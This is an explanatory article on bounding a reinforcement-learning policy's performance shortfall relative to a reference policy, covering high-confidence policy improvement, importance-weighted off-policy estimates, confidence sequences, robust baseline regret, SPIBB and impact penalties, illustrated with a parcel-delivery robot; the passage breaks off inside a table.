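# Bounding an agent's performance shortfall relative to a reference policy in reinforcement learning

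## What a performance shortfall is and what a bound on it states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. In most practical settings, people already have a way to do the job, such as a hospital's dosing protocol or a shop's rule for reordering stock. The performance shortfall of a newly learned way of acting is the amount by which its expected reward falls below that of the existing one. Two families of methods limit the damage a bad replacement can do. Statistical methods bound the shortfall itself, usually with a stated chance of error. Impact penalties discourage the agent from changing its surroundings, regardless of how the changes affect its reward.

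### A robot, a corridor and a shortcut

Researchers usually write the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) define an MDP by a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a bounded reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means here that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

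Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office. Each state consists of the robot's position and facts such as whether a door is open. Its actions are moves, and it earns a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and nothing otherwise. A policy π gives the probability of each available action in each state. The robot's current policy takes six moves along a corridor it has used for months. An untried shortcut would take three moves, but it leads through a door that is locked on some days, and a vase stands in the way.

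The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward shrunk by another factor of γ. The expectation of the return is the policy's performance:

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.9, delivering by the corridor on the sixth move gives a return of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and delivering by the shortcut on the third move gives 8.1. A robot that finds the door locked after two moves has to walk two moves back and take the corridor, so it delivers on the tenth move for a return of about 3.9. If the door is locked on a fraction p of days, the shortcut has an expected return of roughly 8.1 − 4.2p. This is higher than the corridor's return when p is below about 52%, but at 70% it falls to 5.1.

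In this example, the corridor policy is the reference policy, the existing policy against which a new one is judged. Other names for a reference policy are baseline, base, behaviour or safe policy. The shortfall is J(π_ref) − J(π) when this difference is positive and zero otherwise, so a robot that switches to the shortcut in the building with the 70% door has a shortfall of about 0.76.

One more definition turns up often. The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time, with later visits counting for less:

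μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

The term in braces equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that a policy's return, scaled by the same factor, is the average reward under this distribution. The corridor policy makes its last move at t = 5, with weight 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.059. Multiplying this by the reward of 10 gives 0.59, a tenth of the return of 5.9. Every position in the shortcut has weight zero, so records of the corridor policy contain no information about the door. A reward function that the engineers have checked only against corridor trips may therefore be badly wrong about the vase.

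### The guarantee

In safe policy improvement, the task is to find a new policy from logged data such that

P( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_ref) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The tolerance ζ is the largest shortfall the user will accept. The error probability δ is the largest acceptable chance that the new policy's shortfall exceeds ζ. The problem's name slightly overstates the guarantee, since a policy somewhat worse than the reference can satisfy the inequality. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that ζ allows slack and that satisfying the inequality does not necessarily mean improvement.

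The corridor is worth 5.9. With ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the engineers want a procedure that leaves them with a policy worth at least 5.4 in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise of collecting data and choosing a policy. If the days are independent, they can achieve this by visiting the door on three days and switching to the shortcut only if the door is open every time. The shortcut is worth less than 5.4 only if the door is locked on more than about 64% of days, and then the chance of finding it open on all three visits is less than 5%. Two visits would not be enough, because the chance of a wrong switch could reach 13%. With ζ = 0, switching is wrong if the door is locked on more than about 52% of days, and the engineers need five visits. Most of the statistical methods involve a similar trade-off, in which a smaller tolerance requires more data.

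The probability δ is not a property of the policy, because the door is locked with a fixed frequency and the shortcut therefore either falls short or does not. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, stress that calling a policy safe expresses a belief about it given the observed data. In their version, the probability is over the data the engineers might collect. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a Bayesian version, which holds the data fixed and takes the probability over the environments that could have produced them. The inequality looks the same in both versions, but a user who wants to know how often the procedure goes wrong over many uses needs the first.

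Both versions also depend on the future resembling the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that their probabilities become approximate when the environment drifts, as it would if the building got a new caretaker who handled the door differently.

### Why a new policy falls short

The simplest cause of a shortfall is too little data. Engineers who switch after two lucky visits have the right reward function and would have chosen well with a longer record. Two groups of methods address this case. One tests a finished policy on old records, using importance weights to correct for the different policy that produced them. The other trains a policy that copies the reference where the records contain little data.

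More data cannot fix a reward function that omits something the owners care about. Suppose the door is always open and the robot topples the vase on its second move. The reward function has no term for vases, so the shortcut scores 8.1. If the owners would put the loss at 5, the return they care about is 8.1 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, which is 2.3 below the corridor's return. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the vase, a standard example in this field, to show that rewarding one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference about the rest. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) tests for this kind of failure by asking whether it would still occur if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the reward as written. With that policy, the robot would still break the vase but would not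 make the mistake about the door. Some methods respond by keeping the agent's behaviour close to the reference policy's, on the view that the written reward is only a proxy for the true one. The other response is to use impact penalties.

Learning itself can also cause harm. A robot that finds out about the door by walking up to it loses about 2 in return on every day the door is locked, even if it eventually settles on the best route. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms will eventually learn a good policy, but nothing constrains the policies they try along the way. Conservative exploration adds a constraint by returning the agent to the reference policy whenever a trial would lose too much return. A related approach limits how much more likely the agent can be than the reference policy to take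 any action, which limits the risk from the first day of use.

Amodei and colleagues group the causes differently, putting harmful exploration and poor training data under one heading as failures that occur even though the objective is correct. Separating them helps when bounding a shortfall, because a live learner has to act while it is still learning, and a method for logged data does not. Protecting against one cause does not protect against the others. For example, the three-visit rule above would approve the shortcut with the vase in it, and that approval would be correct under the reward the rule uses.

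### Four questions to ask of a bound

Bounds differ in which quantity they limit. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) assumes that the true reward is known and that only the transition probabilities are uncertain. This assumption is common in work on logged data, and under it the guarantee covers the vase only if somebody has already assigned the vase a value in that reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) bounds the improvement in a true reward that the agent never sees. It assumes a known degree of correlation between the true reward and the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a separate loss for violating constraints, such as a false claim in a language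 model's answer to a medical question, so a policy could satisfy this bound and still earn less reward than the one it replaces.

Bounds differ in the baseline they use. Thomas and colleagues use a number that the user picks, which in their experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Laroche and colleagues need the baseline policy itself, because their method copies its action probabilities. They argue that this requirement is more natural when the aim is to improve on an existing policy. If only records of the policy's actions are available, one can estimate the policy from them, as in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019).

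The comparison can go wrong when the reference policy's return is itself uncertain. A common test compares a pessimistic estimate for the new policy with an optimistic one for the reference. Petrik and colleagues show that, with a poor enough model, the reference policy can fail this test against itself. They instead compare both policies under the same possible environment, so that errors affecting both routes, such as a crowded lobby, largely cancel. Neither method helps if the reference policy is bad. Galesloot and colleagues object that "safe" in this literature means only approximately as good as a policy someone has assumed is safe. If the corridor robot runs into people, a new policy can do so too and still satisfy the guarantee.

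The bounds discussed here concern expected return, so they average over chance events such as whether a door is locked. Garcelon and colleagues explain that the same guarantee can't be made for the rewards actually received, because even the optimal policy can have a bad run and fall below the reference. A guarantee on those rewards would need an extra allowance that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

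The other is chance in the data, which the methods treat differently. The guarantee with ζ and δ holds with high probability over the data. Prinster and colleagues bound the expected loss, which also averages over the calibration data, so some datasets will yield a policy whose risk is above the limit. In the robot's case, a procedure with a shortfall of 2 on one dataset in five and none on the rest has an average shortfall of 0.4. It would meet an average limit of 0.5 but fail the high-probability version at δ = 0.05, because it exceeds the limit 20% of the time and only 5% is allowed. The high-probability version, however, does not limit how large the shortfall can be in the remaining 5% of cases.

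A weaker kind of guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) has one for language models that draw N candidate answers and keep the best-scoring one. The rule chooses an N above 1 only when a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the reference is positive, and otherwise falls back to N = 1, but its "no-harm guarantee" is asymptotic. (Readers who know finance should also beware of "expected shortfall", which Laroche and colleagues mention as another name for the mean performance over the worst few per cent of runs. It is not the shortfall defined above.)

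The guarantee of Thomas and colleagues applies separately to each policy that their algorithm proposes, not to a whole run. Their paper gave the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds as at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it gives no information. Thomas adds that the bound may not be tight, so the true chance could be lower.

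Guarantees for live learning cover the whole run in one of two ways. Garcelon and colleagues require the agent's total expected reward to stay, at every moment, above a fixed fraction of what the reference would have collected by then. If that fraction is 90%, three days in the corridor build up enough surplus to allow one day on a route worth only 3.9. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, do not let good episodes offset bad ones. They require every episode to have an expected return above the threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ for all episodes together. They argue that a robot learning to walk should not damage itself in any episode, and that a good total does not prevent such damage. The stricter condition seems right wherever a single bad trip does lasting harm. *Three Worlds for the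 Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which surveys run-long constraints for bandits (decision problems in which actions do not change the state), advises checking a method's assumptions about constraints and feedback before borrowing its guarantee.

### Comparing returns and comparing states

A statistical bound compares the new policy's return with the reference policy's, whereas an impact penalty compares two states of the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which the agent loses reward at each step in proportion to how far the actual state deviates from a baseline state, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

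In the robot example, with the door always open, the shortcut will satisfy a statistical bound computed on the delivery reward even though it breaks the vase, because its return of 8.1 exceeds the reference policy's 5.9. An impact penalty covers the broken vase without anybody having listed vases in advance. But it contains no term for the reference policy's return, and if the engineers set it high enough, the robot's best course is to stay in the depot, where it disturbs nothing but earns no reward and so has a shortfall of 5.9.

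Papers on both subjects use the word "baseline" for different things, which causes confusion. For Petrik and colleagues, the baseline is a policy whose return one must match. For Krakovna and colleagues, it is a state, though they also call the policy that generates this state the "baseline policy". That policy may do nothing at every step, and its return does not affect the penalty. Lindner and colleagues likewise obtain their baseline state by following a "default" or "safe" policy. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested a way of connecting the two ideas in 2016, which was to replace the do-nothing policy with a known safe but suboptimal one and improve from there, much as in robust policy improvement. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), as in most textbooks, "baseline" has a third meaning, unrelated to safety. It is a function of the state that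 one subtracts during training to make the learning signal less noisy.

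## Testing a new policy on logged data before deploying it

Unlike the engineers in the robot example, a hospital often cannot try a new dosing policy even three times, but it has records of what happened under the old one. Thomas and colleagues designed High Confidence Policy Improvement for this situation. Using only these records, the method either approves one new policy or keeps the existing one.

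### One candidate and one test

The records consist of trajectories. A trajectory is one complete run of the task, such as a delivery trip, with its states, actions and rewards in order. The engineers also need to know the probability with which the logging policy, the policy that produced the records, chose each action. They set an error probability δ and a performance threshold, for which they would normally use an estimate of the reference policy's performance. That choice amounts to a tolerance ζ of zero. The procedure then has four steps:

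1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for a single candidate policy.
3. Compute from the test set a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, meaning a number that exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound reaches the threshold. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the reference policy.

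If the engineers skipped the split, tested two bad policies on the same data and deployed whichever passed, the chance of a mistake could reach 2δ, because each test can pass a bad policy with probability δ. A real search covers far more than two policies. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), reports that choosing and testing on the same data produced error rates well above the permitted level in preliminary experiments. With a separate test set, the guarantee holds however the engineers found the candidate. The one-fifth share is a rule of thumb, and Thomas lists finding a better split as an open problem.

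For each policy it considers, the search predicts the lower bound that the test set would give. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. When the training set is small, this search tends to overfit, and the chosen policy looks excellent in training but fails the test. The engineers then miss an improvement, but they don't deploy a bad policy.

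To reduce overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. With a mixing weight of 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 can have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture. Their program sets the mixing weight by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training set and checking how well the policy found on the rest performs on the held-back part.

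### Estimating the return of a policy that has never run

The test set contains trips made under the logging policy, but the engineers want the average return under the candidate. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each trajectory more weight the likelier it is under the candidate. The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is

Pr(τ | π) = Pr(s₁) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · Pr(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

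Only the factors π(aₜ | sₜ) depend on the policy. The others describe the environment, and they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The engineers can therefore compute the importance weight without a model of the environment:

w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_log) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_log(aₜ | sₜ)

The importance-weighted return is w(τ) times the return R(τ). Its average under the logging policy equals the candidate's performance:

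E_log[ w(τ) R(τ) ] = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π_log) · [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_log)] · R(τ) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π) R(τ) = J(π)

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut at random on 5% of its trips, and the candidate policy always takes it. Each logged shortcut trip has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and each corridor trip has a weight of zero. Out of 1,000 trips, about 50 count towards the estimate, which is close to their average return.

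If the robot had never taken the shortcut, every logged trip would have a weight of zero, and the estimate would be zero. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and show that actions missing from the logs can then only lower the expected estimate. The lower bound stays valid, and the shortcut fails the test. Rejecting an untried shortcut is reasonable, but for the same reason, logs from a policy with no randomness cannot support a change of action.

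### How the need for data grows with the length of the task

The weight is a product with one factor per step, so it can become very large or very small. For example, in a task with two actions, the logging policy might choose each with probability 0.5, while the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.9. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. After ten steps the weight can be as high as 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, but only one trajectory in 1,024 reaches that value. The roughly 5% of trajectories with a weight above 1 account for 93% of the total weight.

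A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of trajectories by the mean squared weight to estimate how many unweighted trajectories would be as informative. In the 5% shortcut example, the mean squared weight is 20 and the rule gives 50, the number of trips that counted. In the two-action task, each step multiplies the mean squared weight by 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. After ten steps it is about 141, so 1,000 logged trajectories are about as informative as 7 unweighted ones.

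The same calculation for policies closer to the logging policy gives the following values for 1,000 logged trajectories:

| New policy's probability of the first action | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 676 | 456 | 141 |
| 0.7 | 227 | 51 | less than 1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

For a fixed difference between the policies, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. The table suggests a second reason for mixing the candidate with the initial policy. Moving the candidate from 0.9 to 0.7, halfway to the initial policy's 0.5, raises the value of the data at ten steps from 7 trajectories to 227.

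The problem also appears in practice. In their evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues collected 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each on a version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest they observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

A partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, since later actions cannot have affected it. An estimator that uses this idea did best among several compared in the experiments in Thomas's dissertation. But rewards at the end of a long task are still weighted by the full product, and Thomas concedes that the methods cannot yet handle problems with long trajectories or with a new policy very different from the old one.

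### Three lower bounds and their assumptions

The average weighted return is only an estimate, and the test needs a number that is probably below the true value. The strictest of the three ways to get one is a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true mean. Standard concentration inequalities depend on the largest possible value. On the Mountain Car data, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gives a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

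Thomas and colleagues avoid this by capping every weighted return at some value c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. If the n capped values have average m and standard deviation s, the bound is

m − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap removes too much from the average. The method sets aside one twentieth of the values to choose the cap, c. On the Mountain Car data, a cap of about 100 worked best, and the bound was 0.154. This approach does not rely on a false assumption, but its bound is very conservative.

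The second option is Student's t-test, which uses uncapped values and gives the bound m − t · s/√n. For δ = 0.05 and a large sample, t is about 1.65. The test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is only approximately true, and the approximation can be poor when a few weights are huge.

The third method, the bootstrap, draws 2,000 new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and computes the bound from the distribution of their averages after correcting for bias and skew. It falsely assumes that the existing data represent the true distribution. If the data contain none of the rare large weights, the resamples won't contain any either.

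Thomas and colleagues compared the three bounds on artificial data with a similar long upper tail, allowing an error rate of 5%. The concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test was too conservative on small samples, because a rare large value raises both the average and the standard deviation, so the bound hardly rises. Its error rate approached 5% on large samples. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5% throughout, although it was slightly above 5% in the dissertation's repetition with a million trials. Thomas and colleagues call the method "safe" only with the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" with the other two.

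Suppose the candidate's weighted returns average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the threshold is 0.55 and δ is 0.05. With 400 test trajectories, the standard error is 0.9/√400 = 0.045 and the t-bound is 0.62 − 1.65 × 0.045 = 0.546, so the candidate narrowly fails. With 900 test trajectories, the bound rises to 0.571 and the candidate passes. Only four fifths of the logged trajectories go into the test, so 900 test trajectories require 1,125 logged ones.

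The candidate would still fail the concentration inequality test with 900 test trajectories. Its bound is 0.44 with a cap of 10, assuming the cap barely changes the average and standard deviation. The candidate would need about 3,200 test trajectories to pass this test, compared with about 450 for the t-test.

### Results on a grid, a car and advertisements

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on three problems, each with δ = 0.05. On Mountain Car, they ran it 100 times at each of several data sizes. The version using a concentration inequality never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but improved it with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation was added. The t-test version needed less data, and the bootstrap version needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions went straight to an optimal policy.

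They also built an incremental version, Daedalus, which deploys an approved policy, collects new trajectories and then searches again. Each improved policy produces data that are more informative about even better policies. With 200 trajectories and either the t-test or the bootstrap, Daedalus reached a normalised return between 0.7 and 0.86 on Mountain Car, compared with about 0.6 for a single round.

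The gridworld is a four-by-four board on which every move gives a reward of −1 and a trajectory lasts at most ten moves. In the dissertation's experiments, the initial policy had a normalised return of 0.22. With 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy, and with 700, every version improved it.

The third problem was choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, based on data from a Fortune 20 company. The amount of data needed to test a new policy depends heavily on how often people click. The evaluation paper studied another company's site, where visitors clicked on about 0.4% of the advertisements, so most trajectories contained no reward. The existing policy had an expected return of 0.0765, and the new one 0.086. The 95% lower bound was 0.077 after 2 million trajectories, barely enough to certify an improvement, and 0.0803 after 5 million. The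 site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting this many trajectories was feasible.

In the incremental experiments, no bad policy passed the test on the gridworld or the advertising problem. On Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6%, compared with the 5% allowed. The advertising results average only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence. The Mountain Car result is more convincing because it comes from 100 trials, and it suggests that the test rejects many policies that would have been fine.

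### Repeated tests

These error rates come from a variant called Daedalus2, which the proof does not fully cover. The original Daedalus discards its test data each time it approves a policy, while Daedalus2 keeps the data so that its test set grows. The retained data have already influenced which policy runs and which candidate comes next. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be much smaller than the safety margin in the concentration inequality. The low error rates fit this expectation, though three test problems are too few to establish it in general.

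Even without reused data, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of rounds. The corrected bound of kδ for k rounds follows from Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. If the rounds were independent, the bound for ten rounds at δ = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, instead of 0.50. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the smaller bound holds.

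Engineers who want a total error probability of 5% over ten rounds can set δ to 0.005 in each, but they have to decide on the number of rounds in advance. In the worked test, the lower δ raises the number of test trajectories needed from about 450 to about 1,100.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) removes the need to decide in advance how many times to check the data. A confidence sequence gives a range for the candidate's performance after every new observation, and the chance that any of these ranges excludes the true value is at most δ. The engineers can therefore check the result every hour and stop whenever they like.

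The construction imagines a gambler who bets against the claim that the candidate's performance equals some number v. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. A logged decision with weight w and reward r multiplies this wealth by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v)

where the stakes λ₁ and λ₂ may depend only on earlier data. Weights average 1, and wr averages the candidate's true performance, so if v is correct the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth in such a game ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The engineers can therefore rule out any v against which the gambler's wealth has passed 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.01. Clever bets shrink the range faster, but the guarantee holds for any betting strategy that does not look ahead and cannot push the wealth below zero.

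This result and the two more recent methods below cover only bandits, in which each decision is a single step. Each weight is then a single ratio, so none of the three addresses the exponential growth in long tasks.

### Testing the difference between two policies

High Confidence Policy Improvement compares the new policy's performance with a fixed number. Karampatziakis and colleagues also bound the difference in performance between the new and old policies, by replacing wr in the gambler's bet with wr − r. When both policies give the logged action the same probability, w is 1 and wr − r is zero, so those decisions add no noise.

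Suppose a new policy changes the treatment of only 10% of customers. The old policy gave these customers one of two offers at random, while the new one always gives them the first. Half of all customers buy whichever offer they get. Let r be 1 if a customer buys and 0 otherwise, and let w be the new policy's probability of making the logged offer divided by the old policy's. The variance of wr is 0.30, while the variance of wr − r is 0.05. Testing the difference between the policies therefore needs about a sixth as much data as testing the new policy against a fixed threshold. It also accounts for uncertainty in the old policy's performance, which a fixed threshold ignores.

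Karampatziakis and colleagues use the difference for "gated deployment". Engineers keep running the old policy and replace it with the new one as soon as the range for the difference lies entirely above zero. If the range falls entirely below zero, they discard the new policy. The experiment treated handwritten digit recognition as a decision problem with a reward of 1 for each correct label. The new policy was better by about 0.17, and at δ = 0.01 the method justified deploying it after 657 samples.

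An A/B test, which runs both policies live, needed 440 samples, 220 for each policy. The live test is quicker because it does not need weights. But if the new policy had been worse, the live test would have used it for 220 decisions, while gated deployment would not have used it at all. Where mistakes are serious, waiting for another 217 samples seems worthwhile.

### Changing the policy only where the data are clear

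A candidate that improves most decisions can fail because of a few that the data do not settle. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let the new policy abstain in such cases and hand the decision back to the reference policy. (Baseline bootstrapping uses a similar fallback during training, in tasks with many steps.)

The method is for choosing between two treatments. It uses half of the training data to find the policy with the best estimated result and other policies that do almost as well. Where one of these other policies picks a different treatment from the best policy, the data may not be enough to tell which treatment is better, so the method creates a version of the best policy that abstains there. It then uses the other half of the data to choose which version to keep, counting each abstention as the average reward of the two treatments plus a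 small bonus. A larger bonus leads to more abstention.

To produce a deployable policy, the method replaces each abstention with the reference policy's decision, then tests the difference from the reference on separate data. Sawarni and colleagues do this for five bonuses between 0 and 0.20, in increasing order, and accept the first policy whose lower bound on this difference is above zero. Since five tests give five chances of error, each uses δ/5 = 0.01, which raises the multiplier in the bound from 1.64 to 2.33. The bound relies on a normal approximation, so it is what Thomas and colleagues call semi-safe.

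Sawarni and colleagues compared the abstaining method with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement on synthetic data, using between 200 and 5,000 samples and δ = 0.05. They also compared it with a third method, which selected the policy with the best estimated result and applied the same difference test to it, without abstention. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method kept its error rate at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more samples, it found improvements most often and gained the most. With 500 or fewer, the third method did better.

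The comparison with this competitor is more informative than the one with the 2015 method, because the two methods differ mainly in whether they abstain. The lead over the 2015 method may come partly from testing a difference instead of a fixed threshold. The experiments also used a simple problem with five features, so the size of the gain could well differ on real medical or marketing data.

### Using all the data for both purposes

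Setting aside four fifths of the data for a test leaves little for finding a good policy. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, avoid the split with a bound that holds simultaneously for every policy in a class. The engineers can therefore search for the policy with the best bound, and the bound still holds for the one they choose.

The method treats a policy as a random draw from a collection of fixed decision rules. The logging policy corresponds to a distribution P over these rules, and a new policy to a distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of every new policy is at most its weighted estimate plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, and shrinks with more data. A policy far from the logging policy therefore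 needs a much lower estimated loss to be chosen.

Sakhi and colleagues define the guaranteed improvement as the logging policy's cost minus this upper bound on the new policy's cost. If the best guaranteed improvement is positive, the engineers deploy that policy. Otherwise, they keep collecting data. This rule has the same effect as returning "No Solution Found" but needs no test set. The engineers accept the penalty in exchange for not needing a test set, so the method is useful only if the bound is tight.

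An older bound of the same type never certified an improvement over the logging policy on the four image and video datasets that Sakhi and colleagues converted into decision problems. One of their new bounds certified an improvement in most settings, but sometimes failed when the logging policy strongly favoured particular actions. Another, which takes the variance of the estimate into account, certified an improvement in every setting when they chose its one adjustable constant well. All these results used δ = 0.05.

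### What the test assumes about the reference policy and the future

High Confidence Policy Improvement gives a guarantee relative to the number that the engineers enter for the reference policy's performance. If they enter 0.55 and the true performance is 0.58, a policy that passes the test can fall short of the reference by 0.03 without violating the guarantee. Sakhi and colleagues also treat the logging policy's performance as known, up to an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Tests of the difference between the two policies' performance don't need a separate number, because the logged rewards already show how the reference performs.

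The logs must also come from the environment in which the new policy will run. A Markov decision process can describe changes within a trajectory, such as traffic that builds up during a trip, but every trajectory starts afresh under the same rules. Thomas and colleagues note that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because visitors' behaviour drifts. Daily retraining limits how much behaviour drifts between collecting the logs and using them, but a test restricted to recent logs has less data.

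Sawarni and colleagues consider drift in which the distribution of outcomes moves by at most a distance α. They show that guarding against the worst such shift is equivalent to adding a bonus of α/2 for abstaining, if abstaining means choosing between the two treatments at random. This makes the choice of candidate more robust, but the safety test that follows still relies on the logged outcomes being representative of future ones.

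Repeated improvement can make drift harder to recover from. Thomas points out that Daedalus may converge to a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state. If the environment then changes, the new logs contain little information about other actions, and the engineers may be unable to certify a replacement even when the current policy has become bad. Thomas therefore suggests keeping some randomness in the policy, which slightly lowers the return while conditions are stable.

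## Training a policy that copies the reference where data are scarce

High Confidence Policy Improvement approves or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. Petrik and colleagues saw this as a major limitation of earlier methods and proposed using the new policy in states where the data are good and the reference policy elsewhere.

### The largest guaranteed gain

Their approach starts from a model of the environment, which the engineers estimate by counting. If the logs show the robot reaching the door 50 times and finding it locked 15 times, the estimated probability of a locked door is 0.3. The true probability may differ, so the engineers consider every model whose probabilities lie within a margin of error around the estimates. The margin for each action in each state shrinks as the logs grow. If Ξ is the set of these models and J(π, M) is the performance of policy π in model M, the problem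 is to find

max over π of { min over M in Ξ of [ J(π, M) − J(π_ref, M) ] }

The expression in square brackets is the policy's gain over the reference in one model. Each policy's score is its smallest gain across the models, and the engineers want the policy with the highest score. The reference scores zero because it gains nothing over itself, so the best score is never negative. If the true environment is one of the models, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. Petrik and colleagues call this approach minimising robust baseline regret.

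In one example, the new policy returns 11 in one model and −9 in another, while the reference returns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both models, but a test that compares the new policy's worst return (−9) with the reference's best (10) would reject it.

The policy with the largest guaranteed gain may have to act at random. Suppose there are two possible models, and option A gains 1 over the reference in the first and nothing in the second, while option B does the reverse. Each option alone has a guaranteed gain of zero, but tossing a coin between them gains 0.5 on average in either model.

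Finding the lowest return of a single policy is fairly easy, because a program can work out the worst transition probabilities one state at a time. This doesn't work for the difference between two policies. If both routes pass through a crowded lobby, the crowd slows both, and whether that widens or narrows the gap depends on the rest of the model. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the worst gap is NP-hard by translating logical formulas into the problem. The uncertain transitions represent the variables' truth values, and the gap reaches its lowest possible value only if some assignment makes the formula true. A fast way to find the worst gap would therefore also be a fast way to solve satisfiability, a standard hard problem.

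The difficulty disappears if the engineers know exactly what happens under the reference policy, since its return is then the same in every model. Petrik and colleagues used this idea in an approximate algorithm that sets the margin of error to zero for the actions that the reference takes. On a small grid problem that modelled customers using a website, the algorithm reliably improved on the reference even with few samples, whereas simply optimising the estimated model sometimes gave a policy much worse than the reference. But Laroche and colleagues point out that if the reference takes every action at least occasionally, the algorithm sets every margin to zero and ignores uncertainty.

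### Count, copy and optimise

Laroche and colleagues gave up the best worst-case gain in exchange for a method that is cheap to compute. Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) optimises a policy in the estimated model but allows changes only where there are enough data:

1. Count how often each state-action pair, meaning a particular action in a particular state, appears in the logs.
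2. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the same logs.
3. Mark each pair with fewer than N visits as uncertain.
4. Give every uncertain action the same probability as under the reference policy.
5. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-visited action with the highest estimated value. An action's value is the expected return from taking it and then following the current policy.
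6. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat step 5 until the policy stops changing.

The following table shows step 5 for one state with four actions. The values and probabilities come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, but the visit counts are made up for illustration. The threshold N is 12.

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Reference policy | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
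| A | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
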